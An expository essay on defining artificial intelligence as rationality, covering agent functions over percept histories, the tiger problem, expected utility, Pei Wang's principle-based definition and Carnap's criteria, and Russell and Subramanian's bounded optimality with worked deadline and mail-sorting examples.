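# Intelligence as rationality: defining AI by how a whole history of percepts leads to action

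## Agents, histories and rational choice

Artificial intelligence has no single agreed definition. One family of definitions equates intelligence with rationality, so that a system is intelligent to the extent that it makes the best decisions its experience allows. Researchers in this tradition describe a system from the outside, as a rule that maps everything it has perceived so far to its next action, and then ask which rules are rational. Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), credit Jon Doyle with an early version of the idea, his 1983 proposal to define AI as the computational study of rational behaviour.

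Researchers have since worked the idea out in detail, but they disagree. Russell looks for the best program that a given machine can run. Marcus Hutter, joined by Shane Legg, looks for the agent that does best across all computable environments. Pei Wang defines intelligence as adaptation by a system whose knowledge and resources are never sufficient. A few terms, mostly from decision theory and the study of agents in computer science, make their disagreement easier to follow.

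### Percepts, actions and the agent function

An agent is anything that perceives its surroundings and acts on them. *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of the standard AI textbook by Russell and Peter Norvig, gives the examples of a person with eyes and hands, a robot with cameras and motors, and a program that receives keystrokes and network packets and writes files. A percept is what the agent receives from its environment at one moment. The environment is whatever determines the next percept, given the agent's past actions. Almost anything fits this description, even a pocket calculator, though the textbook remarks that thinking of a calculator as an agent doesn't help anyone understand it better.

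Russell and Subramanian's model divides time into steps. At each step, a filter turns the environment's current state into a percept, which may reveal only part of that state. The agent acts, and a transition function then determines the next state from the current state and the action. The agent's history at any point is the sequence of percepts it has received so far.

The central definition is short. An agent function is a mapping

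f : Oᵗ → A

where A is the set of available actions and Oᵗ is the set of all possible percept histories up to a time t. Russell and Subramanian call these histories prefixes, because each is the opening stretch of a longer life. Using prefixes means that an action can depend on the past but never on percepts still to come. The function also assigns an action to every history that could occur, including all those that never will. Hutter's word for such a mapping is "policy".

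Suppose, for example, that an agent can perceive only light or dark, can only stay or move, and runs for three steps. There are 2 possible percept histories at the first step, 4 at the second and 8 at the third, so a complete table of its behaviour has 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 rows. Each row holds one of two actions, so there are 2¹⁴ = 16,384 ways to fill in the table. Each of these is a different agent function, and a theory of rationality has to specify which one is best.

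The table grows quickly with the number of steps. With ten percepts and twenty steps, it has 10 + 10² + … + 10²⁰ rows, or about 1.1 × 10²⁰. A machine reading a billion rows a second would need about 3,500 years to read it once. The number of agent functions is the number of actions raised to the number of rows, so it grows even faster. Oliehoek, Spaan and Vlassis (2011), in *Optimal and Approximate Q-value Functions for Decentralized POMDPs*, describe this growth as doubly exponential in the number of steps. With only two actions, the number of possible functions for the twenty-step agent is about 3 × 10¹⁹ digits long.

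### Why the latest percept is not enough

An agent can sometimes ignore its history and react only to what it perceives now without acting any worse. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011) states that an agent needs only the current state and the time to act optimally if it can observe the full state of its environment and its total reward is the sum of the rewards it earns at each step.

In most environments, an agent cannot observe everything. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, give the example of a robot in an office building where many corridors look alike. A robot that reacts only to its latest observation has to do the same thing in all of these corridors, wherever it is trying to go.

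In their "tiger problem", an agent faces two closed doors, with a tiger behind one and a large reward behind the other. The agent earns 10 points for opening the door with the reward and loses 100 for opening the one with the tiger. It can also listen, which takes away 1 point and correctly locates the tiger 85% of the time. After the agent opens a door, the game restarts with the tiger behind a random door. Kaelbling and colleagues computed the best policy for an agent that will play for a long time, which is to keep listening until it has heard the tiger two more times on one side than on the other, then open the opposite door. If the first growl comes from the left, the agent listens again, but if the second also comes from the left, it opens the right-hand door. A table with one row per percept cannot express this policy because the same percept leads to different actions.

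How much of the past matters depends on how accurate the percepts are. When Kaelbling and colleagues lowered the accuracy of listening from 85% to 65%, the best policy was to keep listening until one side had five more growls than the other.

### When past actions belong in the history

Russell and Subramanian's histories contain only percepts. Legg and Hutter, in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), also include the agent's actions. They write the history as o₁r₁a₁o₂r₂a₂…, where each percept consists of an observation o and a reward r, and each a is an action. The two conventions are equivalent for a large class of agents.

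If an agent never randomises, anyone who has its table and the list of its percepts can work out everything it did. The first percept gives the first action, the first two percepts give the second action, and so on, so listing the actions as well would add nothing. This is why *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019), which treats only deterministic agents of Legg and Hutter's kind, defines them as functions of observations and rewards alone. In the three-step example, a table that also listed past actions would have 2 + 8 + 32 = 42 rows. Any one deterministic agent could reach only 14 of them, and the entries in the other 28 would not affect its behaviour.

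If an agent chooses its actions by tossing a coin, its percepts no longer determine what it did. This can matter in the tiger problem, where a growl heard after listening is evidence of where the tiger is, but a growl heard after opening a door is equally likely to come from either side and carries no information. An agent that chose at random between listening and opening, and kept no record of its choice, could not tell which kind of growl it had heard. For this reason Oliehoek and colleagues define randomising policies over histories of both actions and observations, and Legg and Hutter, who want to exclude no agent, let their agents assign a probability to each action given the complete history.

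Agents often do not need to choose actions at random. Oliehoek and colleagues proved that for a cooperating team facing a known, finite problem, at least one of the best joint policies is deterministic. Randomising does help an agent without memory, which might otherwise circle forever among places that look alike, and an agent whose opponents exploit predictable play.

### Expected utility

So far nothing makes one table better than another. Decision theory supplies the usual standard, which Frank Ramsey, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, put on a formal footing in the first half of the twentieth century. Each possible outcome gets a number, its utility, that measures how good it is. The expected utility of an act is the average of these numbers, weighted by how probable the act makes each outcome:

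EU(act) = Σ P(outcome, given the act) × U(outcome)

The rational act is the one with the highest expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates the rule with an umbrella. The chance of rain is 0.6. Carrying the umbrella keeps the walker dry but encumbered, which is worth 5 whatever the weather. Leaving it at home is worth 0 in rain and 10 in sunshine, so its expected utility is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4. This is less than 5, so the walker should take the umbrella.

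The sizes of the numbers matter as well as their order. Suppose getting wet is worth 2, carrying the umbrella 4 and walking in the sun without it 8. The ranking of outcomes is the same as before, but leaving the umbrella is now the better choice, by 4.4 to 4.

The same arithmetic explains the rule for the tiger. In every row below, the latest percept is a growl on the left. The figures include only the reward for the next action.

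| Growls heard so far | Chance that the tiger is on the left | Expected utility of opening the right door | Expected utility of listening |
|---|---|---|---|
| right, left | 50% | −45 | −1 |
| left | 85% | −6.5 | −1 |
| left, left | 97% | +6.7 | −1 |

Opening the door is better than listening only in the last row. The earlier growls affect the choice by changing the probabilities.

Russell and Subramanian apply the standard to whole agent functions instead of single acts. A utility function U scores the complete sequence of states that the environment passes through while the agent acts. If the designer is unsure which environment the agent will face, and gives each candidate E a probability p(E), the value of an agent function f is

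V(f) = Σ p(E) × U(the state history that f produces in E)

A perfectly rational agent is one whose function has the highest value of all. The definition includes no penalty for the time the agent takes to decide what to do.

### Rationality without omniscience

An agent can follow the best policy and still open the door with the tiger behind it. After two growls on the left and none on the right, the tiger is behind the right-hand door about 3% of the time. An agent that opens that door then loses 100 points, but its choice was still rational. On Kaelbling and colleagues' numbers, an agent that follows their policy from a fresh start earns about 4 points per round on average, after subtracting the penalties for listening. An omniscient agent, which would know where the tiger was, would earn 10 points every round. Better reasoning can't recover the 6-point difference, because it comes from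 not knowing where the tiger is.

*Intelligent Agents* distinguishes rationality, which maximises expected performance, from perfection, which maximises actual performance. Its example is a man who crosses an empty street to greet a friend and is killed by a cargo door that has fallen from an airliner at 33,000 feet. Nobody would call the crossing foolish. A standard that called it foolish would be useless to a designer, because no one can build a machine that meets it.

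This leniency does not extend to someone who steps into a busy road without looking, even though they perceived no lorry. Given what anyone knows about busy roads, crossing without looking has a poor expected outcome, and looking first, which they could have done, has a better one. Listening at the doors is also a way of gathering information before acting. An agent that maximises expected utility will gather information when it is likely to improve the agent's later choices by more than the agent gives up to get it.

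What an agent ought to do therefore depends on what it has perceived, the actions open to it, the measure of success, and what it knew before its first percept. This prior knowledge is difficult to specify. In the tiger problem the designers supply the probabilities, but an agent in an unfamiliar world still needs a starting point. Hutter proposes the universal prior, which weights all computable hypotheses and favours those with shorter programs.

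### The function and the program

An agent function is a mathematical object, which an agent program implements by running on a machine. The function takes the whole history of percepts as input, whereas the program receives only the current percept, because that is all the environment delivers at any moment. The program therefore has to store something about the past if the past is to influence its action. Russell and Subramanian describe a step in which the machine takes the program, its internal state and the new percept, and produces an updated internal state and an action. Running the program on every possible sequence of percepts generates a complete table, which is the agent function that the program implements on that machine.

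The stored state can be far smaller than the history. For the tiger problem, a program needs only a counter for the difference between left and right growls, reset whenever a door opens. The textbook's example is a vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares. It perceives which square it is on and whether that square is dirty, so there are four possible percepts. Over 1,000 steps, the number of rows in its table has more than 600 digits. A short program can produce the same behaviour by cleaning the square if it is dirty and otherwise moving to the other square. If a machine could hold the entire table, a program that looked up each action in it would behave identically. Very different programs can therefore have the same agent function, so a description of behaviour alone is not enough to distinguish them.

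Conversely, one program can yield different agent functions on different machines. The agent function specifies what the agent does at each step, which may be nothing while the program is still calculating. On a slower machine, the same program spends more steps doing nothing, and its eventual action may respond to a percept that is long out of date. Some agent functions, including many perfectly rational ones, have no program that can produce their actions on time on a given machine, and Russell's definition of intelligence excludes them.

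## What a definition by principle is meant to capture

An agent function records what a system would do after any experience it might have. A researcher can judge intelligence by this function, by how a system's parts are arranged, or by which problems it can solve. In *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Wang compares these options, extending an analysis he began in 2008. He places the rationality tradition, including his own work, under the heading "Principle-AI". Principle-AI researchers identify intelligence with a general rule that links a system's lifelong experience to its behaviour.

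### Four tests of a working definition

Wang distinguishes dictionary definitions from working definitions. A dictionary definition describes how people use a word, and for AI it is easy to give: AI is whatever AI researchers do. A working definition states what a research project is trying to build. Wang thinks no working definition is the correct one, but some are better than others. He compares them using four tests that the philosopher Rudolf Carnap applied to definitions of probability in 1950.

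The first criterion is similarity to common usage. For Wang, a definition of intelligence has to apply to an ordinary human being and allow for intelligent animals, machines and extraterrestrials. It also can't apply to everything, because most people would not call a program that sorts lists intelligent. The match with common usage can be loose. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (Chen, 2026) retells Carnap's example of the word "fish", which could include whales and seals in everyday use. Zoologists adopted a narrower concept that fits everyday speech less well but is more useful to them.

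An exact definition settles whether something is intelligent, or how intelligent it is. Wang therefore rejects definitions that rest on words like "mind" or "thinking" without defining them. He prefers formal definitions but warns that a formula still needs interpreting. The axioms of probability, for example, are exact, but people still argue about how to apply them. A fruitful definition guides research, above all by specifying which features of the human mind designers should reproduce and which they should ignore. The last test is simplicity, which Carnap considered less important than the other three.

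The tests of a good definition can conflict. Chen imagines defining intelligence as the time someone takes to run 100 metres, which would be exact and simple but unrelated to what people mean by the word. Wang sees no objective way to combine the scores, since researchers weight the tests differently.

### Five ways to resemble a human

The human mind is the standard example of intelligence, so Wang asks in what respect a computer should be like it. He describes an agent over time by its percepts P = ⟨p₀, …, pₜ⟩, its internal states S = ⟨s₀, …, sₜ⟩ and its actions A = ⟨a₀, …, aₜ⟩. In the table, plain letters refer to the computer, letters with a prime (′) refer to the human, and ≈ means "is similar to".

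| Sense | What has to be similar | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | Percepts, internal states and actions | P ≈ P′, S ≈ S′, A ≈ A′ |
| Behaviour | Percepts and actions | P ≈ P′, A ≈ A′ |
| Capability | The answer to a particular problem | pᵢ ≈ p′ⱼ and aᵢ ≈ a′ⱼ, for some moments i and j |
| Function | The mapping from a problem to its answer | aᵢ = f(pᵢ), a′ⱼ = f′(p′ⱼ), f ≈ f′ |
| Principle | The mapping from all experience to all behaviour | A = F(P), A′ = F′(P′), F ≈ F′ |

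Projects that simulate the brain pursue AI in the structural sense. Wang compares them to an engineer who wants to fly but considers only flying like a bird, which rules out many good designs.

In the behavioural sense, what happens inside the machine doesn't matter. The best-known example is Alan Turing's test, in which a machine has to converse so much like a person that a judge can't tell the difference. Turing offered passing the test as a sufficient condition for thinking and accepted that a machine might think very differently from a person. Wang objects that human conversation reflects human bodies, evolution and culture as well as intelligence, so an intelligent extraterrestrial would fail the test.

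Under the capability sense, a system is intelligent if it solves the right problems. In 2005, the AI researcher Nils Nilsson proposed such a test, the "employment test", which would measure progress by the share of human jobs that programs can do acceptably. But it is hard to say which problems require intelligence. If all of them do, AI is just another name for computing, and if the only ones that do are those computers cannot yet solve, a problem stops counting once a computer solves it. Stone (2020), in *A Broader, More Inclusive Definition of AI*, objects that Wang's account limits the capability sense to matching people, when game-playing programs already outperform them. This is a fair criticism of Wang's formula, which compares the computer's answer with a human's, but elsewhere in the article Wang expects machines to overtake people by this standard.

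Defining AI by function divides intelligence into abilities such as search, planning and learning, which correspond to the chapters of an AI textbook. Each ability is a mapping from problems to answers, and the computer's mapping should be like the human one even if the two never face the same problem. Wang argues that this approach has fragmented the field because researchers specify each ability separately, on assumptions that often conflict, and then struggle to combine the results.

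### From all experience to all behaviour

In a definition by principle, the function F maps everything an agent perceives over its life to everything it does. A human and a computer can have different percepts and different actions, as long as their actions depend on their percepts in a similar way. Wang thinks a machine without human experience should not behave like a human at all, because its behaviour should reflect its own past.

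An f maps a single percept to an action, while an F maps a history of percepts to an action. The best policy in the tiger problem needs an F, because it depends on earlier growls as well as the latest one. A designer could use an f instead by presenting the whole record of growls as a single percept, but would then have decided in advance which parts of the past matter.

Suppose two robots run the same learning program and have to cross roads, one in London and one in Paris. The program's only rule is to look first in the direction from which the nearest car has most often come. After ten crossings, the London robot has met nine cars from the right and one from the left, and the Paris robot has met the reverse. At the same empty kerb, the London robot now looks right first and the Paris robot looks left. Their responses to the same percept differ, but F is identical in both, so each would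 look the other way if it had learned in the other city.

If the Paris robot moves to London, where the nearest car always comes from the right, it will keep looking left at first. After eight cars in London, it will have counted nine from each side, and the next one will make it look right, reversing its behaviour without any change in F.

A sorting program, by contrast, always returns 1, 2, 3 when given the list 3, 1, 2, whatever it has sorted before. It too has an F, but this F only applies the same f to each percept in turn, so the program's past inputs don't affect its current output. Wang regards an unchanging ability as the opposite of intelligence. He calls it instinct in animals and computation in computers.

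Wang's formula needs a restriction that he doesn't state: any two percept streams that agree up to a given moment must produce actions that agree up to that moment. Without it, an early action could depend on a later percept. One such mapping has the robot always look toward where the next car will come from, and no agent could follow it. Russell and Subramanian's agent functions meet this condition automatically, because their input stops at the current percept. Applying an agent function at every step produces the whole stream of actions, and therefore an F. The restriction rules out most mappings. An agent with two percepts, two actions and three steps has 8 possible percept streams and 8 possible action streams, so there are 8⁸ = 16,777,216 mappings between them. Only 16,384 of these, or one in 1,024, correspond to agent functions.

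### The principle does the work

Every system maps its history of percepts to actions, even a giant lookup table or a stone, which does nothing regardless of what happens to it. A mapping can also depend on past experience without being intelligent. For example, a robot that checks for traffic first in the direction from which cars have come *least* often is using its experience, but in a way that will probably get it hit. The formula A = F(P) therefore defines intelligence only when combined with a principle that picks out the good mappings, and Russell, Hutter and Wang disagree about what that principle should be.

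The principle is also needed to explain what F ≈ F′ means, because Wang gives no measure of how far apart two mappings are. Counting the histories on which they agree would not help much, since two robots could agree on almost every history and still differ at the one busy road. A close copy of the human mapping would also reproduce human hunger and fear, which Wang does not want to require of a machine. The most natural reading is that two mappings are similar if they follow the same rule for learning from experience and acting on it.

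Wang concludes from this that if intelligence is a set of principles, there is no room for "superintelligence". He argues that a machine that followed the principles might outdo people on many problems but would remain comprehensible, because people would already understand the principles. His conclusion does not follow, because he treats intelligence as a matter of degree and allows that one system can adapt more efficiently than another, which leaves open how far a machine could exceed humans. And someone who knows the rule behind a mapping may still be unable to work out what it will produce after a billion percepts.

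### How answers can change while the mapping stays fixed

In his article, Wang defines intelligence by a lifelong mapping, yet he writes that NARS, the reasoning system he designed to work with insufficient knowledge and resources, has no fixed mapping from problems to answers. These claims can seem contradictory. When given the same task twice, NARS may process it differently and reach a different result, because its beliefs and its other tasks have changed in the meantime.

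The two claims are about different inputs. The system's answer depends on both the question and its internal state, which results from everything that has happened to it. An observer who records only questions and answers will see the same question receive different answers, so no function maps questions to answers. If the observer also records the complete history, the inconsistency disappears. Two copies of a deterministic learner that received the same percepts at the same times, on identical machines, would always behave identically. In NARS, the rules for making inferences and managing memory are mostly built in, while beliefs and skills come mostly from experience and remain open to revision.

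Wang accepts that each step NARS takes is algorithmic, but he denies that NARS has an algorithm for each type of problem, because its internal state never repeats and so the same process may never happen again. Rapaport (2020), in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, thinks this overstates the contrast with computation. AI researchers have relied on heuristics from the beginning, and he defines a heuristic as an algorithm that solves a different problem whose solution is good enough for the original one. He also points out that nobody said AI needed a single algorithm for everything.

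Rapaport is right that settling for a good-enough answer does not take a system outside computation. Learning doesn't either, since a computer can calculate the robots' F just as it can sort a list. That leaves Wang's distinction as one between systems that always treat a type of problem the same way and systems whose treatment changes with experience. A fixed heuristic is in the first group, along with the sorting program.

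### Whether there is one principle to find

A more basic objection is that intelligence may have no single principle behind it, because the phenomena people associate with it are too complicated and varied for a neat explanation. Wang reports that critics have called the search for such a principle "physics envy", and cites a 1990 essay by Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, on "neat" and "scruffy" approaches to the field. Wang concedes that most people will remain unconvinced until someone builds a system on such a principle and it is widely recognized as intelligent.

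Varied behaviour is weak evidence against him, because a single rule gave the two robots opposite habits. Finding that memory, vision and language each follow their own rules would be stronger evidence. A person would then still have an F, but it might have no short description.

Rapaport would be comfortable with that result. He defines AI as "computational cognition", the study of how much of cognition is computable, where cognition includes belief, emotion, language, memory and planning, among other things. Separate modules with a central coordinator might be enough to produce all of these, and mathematics and physics have progressed despite being fragmented. Wang is less hopeful because of his experience with AI. He thinks modules built on incompatible theories are hard to join, and that better engineering will not solve the problem.

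Stone objects to any attempt to decide what "counts" as AI, and prefers a "big tent" in which many working definitions coexist. Wang partly agrees, since he accepts that all five senses are legitimate and does not expect researchers to agree on one soon. But he argues that the senses call for different designs, so a project has to choose one as its main aim. The remaining dispute is whether the people pursuing these aims belong to one field or to several that share a name, and the principle sense is a reasonable aim in either case.

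### How the definitions fare on the four tests

Stone also argues that Wang's own definition fails the test of exactness. Wang needs two and a half pages to explain what adapting with insufficient knowledge and resources means. Stone notes that "adapt to its environment" does not by itself imply anything about beliefs, tasks or problems. The criticism applies less to Russell and Hutter, who define intelligence mathematically. Wang admires the exactness and simplicity of Legg and Hutter's definition, but considers it weaker on similarity and fruitfulness.

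Critics have questioned whether the role Wang's definition gives to success fits common usage. When the Paris robot first arrives in London and looks left, it is adapting by Wang's standard because it is acting on its experience, even if a car then hits it from the right. *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, a reply to Wang, suggests giving task success a slightly larger role, which would bring the definition closer to how people talk about animals and human experts. Russell and Hutter already include success, because they rank agents by expected utility or reward.

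Chen's assessment, published in January 2026, is the most systematic of these. It applies Carnap's tests to six definitions of intelligence: IQ scores, complex problem solving, reward maximisation, adaptation to an environment, learning efficiency and prediction. Chen discusses Wang's definition under adaptation, together with Legg and Hutter's, and notes that Wang's is popular. In a 2018 survey of researchers and engineers by Dagmar Monett and Colin Lewis, 56% of respondents agreed with Wang's definition, more than agreed with any of the other eight.

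Chen rates adaptation highly for simplicity as a definition of intelligence but considers it far too broad, since bacteria adapt, some viruses can infect several species, and tardigrades survive freezing. Chen adds that the definition can't account for planning, because it concerns an agent's response to its present surroundings. Neither criticism does much to weaken Wang's definition, which counts only changes that a single system makes within its lifetime in response to its own experience. This excludes a tardigrade's inherited toughness, though a bacterium that adjusts to its surroundings might count as very slightly intelligent. Wang also describes adaptation as using the past to predict the future, which planning requires.

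Chen uses the marshmallow experiment, in which children who put off eating a treat receive a larger one, to argue against reward maximisation. If a tester scores reward moment by moment, the greedy child looks more intelligent. A tester who waits and scores only the outcome can't distinguish a child who foresaw it from one who was lucky. Russell and Hutter avoid the first problem because they evaluate whole histories. In theory they also avoid the second, because an agent function covers what the child would have done in other circumstances, where a child who had only been lucky would do worse.

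But in practice, a tester never sees the whole function. One life of the three-step agent reveals 3 of the 14 rows in its table. A tester can restart a program and give it different percepts, but can't do this with a person. Chen makes a related complaint about adaptation, that nobody can list every environment and task, so any test relies on a sample that may be unrepresentative. This makes a definition by principle less fruitful for anyone who wants to compare people with machines, as Chen does. It matters less to someone who wants a design goal, as Wang did.

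Chen proposes that intelligence is the ability to predict the future accurately and to benefit from the prediction. On this account, an intelligent agent foresees what its actions will lead to and chooses one that leaves it better off. Foresight and benefit correspond to the probabilities and utilities of decision theory, so Chen's alternative is close to the rationality tradition.

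## Russell: the best program for a given machine

In decision theory, the rational action is the one with the highest expected utility. A real agent needs time to work out which action that is, and its surroundings can change in the meantime. An essay on Edge gives the example of deciding to pull a pedestrian out of the path of an oncoming car, which isn't much use if the decision takes more than a few seconds.

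Russell's definition of intelligence takes this delay into account. Russell and Subramanian consider four properties that AI researchers could aim for: perfect rationality, calculative rationality, metalevel rationality and bounded optimality. They choose bounded optimality, which an agent has if its program does at least as well as any other program its machine could run.

### Right answers that come too late

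A perfectly rational agent takes the best action at every moment, given what it has perceived so far. Choosing an action takes computation, which takes time, so Russell and Subramanian conclude that no such agent exists outside trivial environments. In *Defining Intelligence* (2017), Russell calls perfect rationality a "nonstarter" as an objective for AI. Nobody can maximise utility even in chess, where the rules are known and every piece is visible, and most of the world is far more complicated.

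Calculative rationality is a weaker standard, which an agent meets if it eventually returns the action that would have been best when it started thinking. Some planning programs meet it, but it guarantees very little. Russell and Subramanian note that a calculatively rational chess program will choose the right move but may take 10⁵⁰ times too long. If the move were due in three minutes, the program would need more than 10³⁴ times the current age of the universe.

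Such a program's agent function is very different from a perfect player's, because the program does nothing while it calculates, even after it has run out of time and lost the game.

Early AI researchers had reasons to accept the weaker standard. John McCarthy, a founder of the field, thought AI should first establish what programs could do in principle and worry about efficiency later. Researchers therefore wrote programs that were correct in principle and then tried to speed them up. Russell and Subramanian suspect that these programs are poor starting points for building agents that act well in real time, but acknowledge that they have not proved it.

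### Deciding what to compute

An agent that is short of time could choose its computations as carefully as its actions. The economist Herbert Simon was an early advocate of accounting for such limits. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, he introduced the term "bounded rationality" in 1957 while arguing that economists should stop assuming people are perfectly rational. Simon mostly studied "satisficing", in which an agent deliberates until it finds an option that meets a preset "aspiration level". In 1971, the statistician I. J. Good distinguished perfect rationality, or "type I", from "type II" rationality, which also accounts for the resources used in deliberating.

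Suppose a chess player is choosing between two moves. Move A seems to win 60% of the time and move B 50%. Another minute of analysis has a one in four chance of showing that B wins 80% of the time, and will otherwise show that it wins only 40%. If B turns out better, the player switches to it and gains 20 percentage points. If not, the player keeps A and gains nothing, so the analysis adds 5 points on average. It is worth doing only if a minute on the clock is worth less than that. Analysis that could raise B to 55% at most would be worthless, because the player would choose A anyway.

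*Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (2025) gives the general rule that the value of a computation is the expected improvement in the decision minus the utility lost by deliberating. A computation can also be valuable because it makes later computations possible. The calculation resembles the one for listening in the tiger problem, except that computation draws out the consequences of information the agent already has instead of bringing in new evidence.

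Russell and Subramanian call the ideal version of this metalevel rationality. A metalevel rational agent finds the best combination of computations and action for every decision. But the player also needs time to estimate the 60%, the one in four and the 5 points, and choosing the best computations is often harder than the original decision. For a single chess move, the ideal sequence of computations is any that arrives at the best move before time runs out, and an agent could hardly pick one reliably without already knowing the best move. Russell and Subramanian acknowledge that Simon and Good may have had something less demanding in mind.

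An agent can still benefit from rough estimates of what is worth computing. Russell and Eric Wefald developed a way to do part of this reasoning in advance, so that a program can quickly estimate how each computation will affect its choice. Russell applied the approach to game-playing programs, which look ahead through possible sequences of moves. Such a program gains little from exploring how to win after a stupid reply, because the opponent probably won't make it. Russell argues that the same principle works for puzzles, two-player games and games of chance, which otherwise need separate algorithms.

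Researchers now apply metareasoning, or reasoning about reasoning, to language models. *Thinking Before Thinking* (2026) tested an agent that explicitly decides what work is worth doing. The agent beat direct control in every matched comparison at the main budget settings, across three frontier models and four benchmarks. Direct control often stopped improving as the budget grew, while the metareasoning agent kept improving. *Thinking Hard, Not Smart* (2026) reports that reasoning models fail to ration their computation across questions. These findings support Russell and Subramanian's view that approximate metareasoning is useful, but they don't provide a standard for how much of it an agent should do.

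### Choosing a program instead of an action

Designers choose an agent's program, which then generates its computations and actions. Russell and Subramanian therefore apply the test of optimality to programs rather than to individual actions or computations.

They call the machine that runs the program an architecture, M, and write L_M for the set of all programs that it can run. A program l running on M produces an agent function, Agent(l, M). The functions that M can produce in this way are the feasible ones:

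Feasible(M) = {f : f = Agent(l, M) for some l in L_M}

The value V of an agent function is its expected utility across the environments that the agent might face. Perfect rationality and bounded optimality use the same V but maximise it over different sets:

f_opt = argmax V(f), over all agent functions f

l_opt = argmax V(Agent(l, M)), over all programs l in L_M

Here "argmax" means the function or program that gives the highest value. In most environments, f_opt is not in Feasible(M), so no program for the machine can match it.

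Feasibility is a much stricter requirement than computability. A function is computable if some program returns the right output, however long that takes, but it is feasible on M only if some program running on M produces every action at the right moment. Perfect chess is computable, because a program could in principle search every line of play to the end, but a standard computer running that program would run out of time.

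Memory rules out many more functions. Russell and Subramanian consider a computer with eight megabytes (2²⁶ bits) of program memory, which they state can hold any of 2^(2²⁶) possible programs. That number is about 20 million digits long, whereas the number of agent functions is about 3 × 10¹⁹ digits long even for the earlier twenty-step agent. Each program produces only one agent function, so the computer could implement only a minute fraction of these functions, however fast it ran.

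Only a small fraction of the 2^(2²⁶) programs play legal chess. But the number of programs is finite, so at least one has the best expected results under tournament conditions. Russell wanted a definition of intelligence that "would necessarily have a solution" in this way, whereas perfect rationality requires something no machine can do.

Russell concludes that the idea of a rational action makes no sense for a bounded agent. We can ask which program would do best on average, but if the agent cannot calculate what it ought to do, there is no further fact about what it ought to do instead. The best chess program for a small computer may therefore blunder in some positions, if no program that avoids those blunders does better overall. Russell and Subramanian compare this with the shift in moral philosophy from judging individual acts to judging general rules for acting.

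The best program also depends on the environments, their probabilities and the utility function, all of which the designer has to supply. This doesn't suit Wang's systems, which have to be open to any task. The utility function particularly worries Russell, who has since warned that a very capable machine could achieve the objective people gave it and leave them unhappy with the result.

### Working against a deadline

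Russell and Subramanian proved that some simple agents are bounded-optimal. These agents face a series of separate decisions under time pressure. Each agent's program is a list of rules that the machine runs in order. Each rule takes a fixed time and recommends an action of known average quality. When time runs out, the agent follows the best rule it has finished.

In their example, rule 1 has a quality of 0.2 and takes 2 seconds, rule 2 has a quality of 0.5 and takes 5 seconds, and rule 3 has a quality of 0.7 and takes 7 seconds. The deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment in the next 10 seconds. The agent receives a signal when the deadline arrives, but no earlier warning.

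Suppose the agent runs all three rules in order. It finishes rule 1 after 2 seconds and rule 2 after 7, and it would need 14 seconds to finish rule 3, which is too long. The deadline has a 20% chance of arriving before any rule is finished, a 50% chance of arriving when only rule 1 is finished, and a 30% chance of arriving after rule 2 is finished. The expected score is

0.2 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25

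The table compares this program with some others, and with what each would score if the deadline were fixed.

| Rules in the program | Deadline at a random time within 10 seconds | Deadline at exactly 6 seconds | Deadline at exactly 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.21 | 0 | 0.7 |
| 1, then 2 | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 1, then 2, then 3 | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

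With a fixed deadline, the best program is always the single highest-quality rule that finishes in time. Rule 3 is best if the agent has exactly 10 seconds, but it does worse than rule 2 if the deadline could come sooner. Russell and Subramanian also consider cases with no deadline but the same penalty for every second, as when a taxi is waiting. The best program is again a single rule, the one with the highest quality after subtracting the penalty for its running time.

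When the deadline is uncertain, running a quick rule first can give the agent an answer to use if time runs out before a slower rule finishes. In this example there is no net benefit, because each rule's quality is one-tenth of its running time in seconds. The agent gains an early answer by running rule 1 first, but loses just as much by finishing rule 2 later. If rule 1 took only 1 second with the same quality, running it before rule 2 would score 0.30, compared with 0.25 for rule 2 alone.

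### The mail sorter

Russell and Subramanian tested the idea on a simulated machine that reads postcodes and sorts letters into bins. The machine has to deal with each letter before the next one arrives, which happens at an unpredictable time. It scores 1 for a letter in the correct bin and 0 for one in the wrong bin. It can also reject a letter, which is at least as good as sending it to the wrong bin.

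The machine could use any of 40 neural networks, with running times from 1 to 40. The simulation modelled slower networks as more accurate, giving a network with running time t a 1 − e^(−0.9t) chance of a correct reading. Accuracy is therefore 59% at t = 1, 83% at t = 2 and 99.5% at t = 6, so most of the gain comes at short running times.

A real sorting system from 1992 used a single network. Russell and Subramanian compared the best sequence of networks with the best single network and with two simpler policies. One policy chose the network that would finish in time for 50% of letters, and the other chose the one that would do so for 90%. All four programs could reject a letter if no network had finished.

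The best sequence and the best single network both peaked at about six letters a minute, where the sequence did about 7% better. Both ran on the same machine, so the gain came only from changing the program. When letters came more slowly, the sequence still did better because it rejected fewer of them. The 50% policy did well only when letters came very quickly, and the 90% policy did poorly at that speed.

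In a second simulation, letters arrived every 20 seconds on average, and Russell and Subramanian varied how irregular the arrivals were. The sequence's performance barely changed, and its lead over the best single network grew as arrivals became less regular. They suggest that a bounded agent in an unpredictable world should have several default behaviours, from quick and crude to slow and sophisticated. The 7% figure depends on an assumed accuracy curve, so it is a poor guide to what a real sorting office would gain, but it shows that a designer who picks the best single component can miss a better program for the same machine.

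### When the agent's rules have to be learned

So far, the designer has known how good each rule is. Russell and Subramanian also consider a designer who has to learn the rules from examples and estimate their quality. Suppose that each learned rule is within ε of the best possible rule with the same running time, and that each quality estimate is within ε_q of the truth. The designer then uses the estimates to assemble a program l. Its shortfall has a simple limit:

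V(l_opt) − V(l) ≤ ε + 2ε_q

The estimation error counts twice because the designer may overrate the chosen program by ε_q and underrate a better one by the same amount. If the rules are within 0.02 of the best and the estimates are within 0.01 of the truth, the program loses at most 0.04.

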